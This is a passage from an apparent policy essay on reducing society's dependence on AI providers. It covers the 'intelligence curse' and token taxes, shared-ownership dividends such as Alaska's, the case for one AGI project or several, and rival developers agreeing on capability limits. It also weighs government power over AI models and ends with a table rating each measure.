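If these measures fail and AI does most of the work, people will need another source of income and influence. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that companies and governments that earn their money from AI will have little reason to invest in people. The name refers to the resource curse, the tendency of some states rich in oil or minerals to neglect their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues made much the same comparison. Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that makes people more useful instead of replacing them, and want democracies to strengthen their institutions before people lose their economic leverage.

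The evidence from oil states is mixed. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) describes Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as oil-dependent states where most citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens, though neither lets them choose their rulers. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) studied countries as far back as 1800 and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied that the harm to democracy appears only from about 1980, after many governments had taken over the oil revenue from foreign companies.

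If Andersen and Ross are right, the key factor is who receives the money. A government that depended on taxes from AI companies would resemble an oil state after nationalisation. The tax would therefore solve the problem of income but could make the problem of control worse.

Irwin and colleagues recommend research into a token tax, a surcharge on the use of AI models. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and providers often charge by the token. The provider would owe a percentage of what it bills. The customer's country of residence would collect the tax, so countries without chips or AI companies would also benefit. Cloud companies would check providers' token counts for the government, with fixed average rates or a closer inspection as the fallback.

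This tax would do little to keep human providers in business. In the earlier example, a translator charged $300 for a job that AI did for $20, so the tax would have to be 1,400% to make the prices equal. Irwin and colleagues would also tax only final consumption, to avoid discouraging investment, so a company that replaced its translators with AI would pay nothing. That fits poorly with their description of robot taxes as a way to stop the tax system from favouring machines over workers. The tax would also be hard to collect from people who run a model on their own computers, since no provider bills them, and the tax office would come to depend on the same few cloud companies as everyone else.

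Governments could instead give everyone a share in the companies' profits. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Two years later, voters elected a candidate who had promised a larger dividend. Residents therefore had some political influence over the dividend, and its security depended on that influence.

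Shared ownership can also change what people want from the AI market. A pensioner whose income comes from AI profits gains when AI firms raise their prices and when more people come to rely on those firms. In the formula for shared interests, this gives some of the customers' own representatives a positive s.

### One project or several

The measures that let more providers into the market can make a disaster more likely if AI is dangerous. In *Racing to the precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model several teams competing to build a transformative AI. Each team decides how much of its ability to give up for safety. The team with the most ability left wins, and the less it gave up, the more likely it is to cause a disaster. Adding teams can increase the danger, especially if taking risks helps a team more than skill does. Hostility between teams can also increase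 it, because each team then minds losing more. So can knowing each other's abilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows that cutting back on safety could win the race.

More developers also means more chances to make a mistaken release. Suppose each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, independently of the others. With one developer the chance of a release is 10%, but with five it is

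1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

Thieves also have more targets. For these reasons, some people have proposed a single project run by one government or several.

In *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively concluded that merging the American companies' AGI projects into one would be a bad idea. A merger would end the companies' race with each other, but could intensify the race with China. A single project might guard its models better, but it would also be a more attractive target. The clearest effect they found was a concentration of power, because whoever ran the project would face no competitor with comparable AI.

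For customers, a single project would be the extreme case of dependence on one firm. It would also remove the rivals that can expose a bad product, as the maker of the better drug does in Collina and colleagues' theory. But customers could have five providers without having five developers of the most dangerous models. A hospital needs software that reads scans, not software that can break into every major operating system. A government could restrict the development of a few hazardous capabilities and leave the rest of the market open. This compromise is harder if the same general model has both kinds of ability, as the leading models do now. If the restricted project used its private models to take over its customers' businesses, the compromise would fail, and an order like the one imposed on AT&T would be worth the trouble.

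### Agreements among rivals

Developers could also agree to limit the race. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on how far their models may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before exceeding one. The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions of the next token are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

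In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's figures on this measure and offered to work with OpenAI. Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

An agreement of this kind could make AI safer, but competition authorities have good reason to be suspicious when rivals agree not to outdo each other. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for an agreement with Daimler, which escaped a fine because it had revealed the scheme. The three had developed equipment for cleaning diesel exhaust and then agreed not to compete by cleaning it better than the law required. Much of what they did was technical cooperation, and they could have described all of it that way.

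The effect on customers would depend on which companies and models the limit covered. If leading companies stopped for six months and followers three months behind did not, the followers would catch up halfway through, and customers would have more providers of equal quality. If the limit applied only to released models, the leaders could keep developing in private and end up further ahead. Companies need to share capability figures to verify that everyone is complying, but sharing them also makes it easier to coordinate on other things, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model it can make a race more dangerous if the agreement breaks down.

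Customers would be safer if a public body set the limits and published its reasons, and if the agreement did not cover prices, customers or terms of service. The companies would then find it hard to use the agreement to hide any other arrangement.

### Power for the government

A public body that sets limits can also use them for other purposes. The US government had Fable 5 withdrawn within hours in June 2026, and it kept the power to do so again after Anthropic met its conditions. Licences, tests before release, public computing power and taxes would all give governments more power of this kind. Any provider would find it hard to refuse a government that decides which models are safe, buys them for its army and rents out the computers they run on, and the people it governs would in turn depend on that government.

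Some measures carry less of this risk than others. The Swiss government could not take Apertus away from people who have already downloaded it. Subsidised training and fallback drills leave skills with hospitals and their staff, and give officials little power over AI companies. Switching rights do not require an official to decide who deserves them. The risk is greatest when officials have wide discretion to approve or withdraw a model. Governments could reduce it by publishing their criteria, providing quick access to the courts, and keeping the body that tests models separate from the departments that buy them. All three safeguards would make it slower to stop a model that really was dangerous.

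The table gives a rough judgement of how much each measure would reduce each kind of dependence.

| Measure | On one firm | On shared suppliers | On AI as a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching rights | Much | Little | None |
| Exit plans and supervision of suppliers | Much | Some | Little, unless the plan relies on people |
| Merger control and compulsory licensing | Much | Some, if they cover chips and clouds | None |
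| Open-weight and public models | Much | Some, depending on where they run | None |
| Liability, disclosure and testing | Some | Little | Little |
| Training posts, practice and drills | Some | Some | Much |
| Right to reach a person | Some | Some | Some, if the person can manage without AI |
| Pooled human knowledge | Little | Little | Some |
| Halt and accuracy limit | None | None | Much in theory, but hard to enforce |
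| Token taxes and shared ownership | None | None | None, but they replace lost income |
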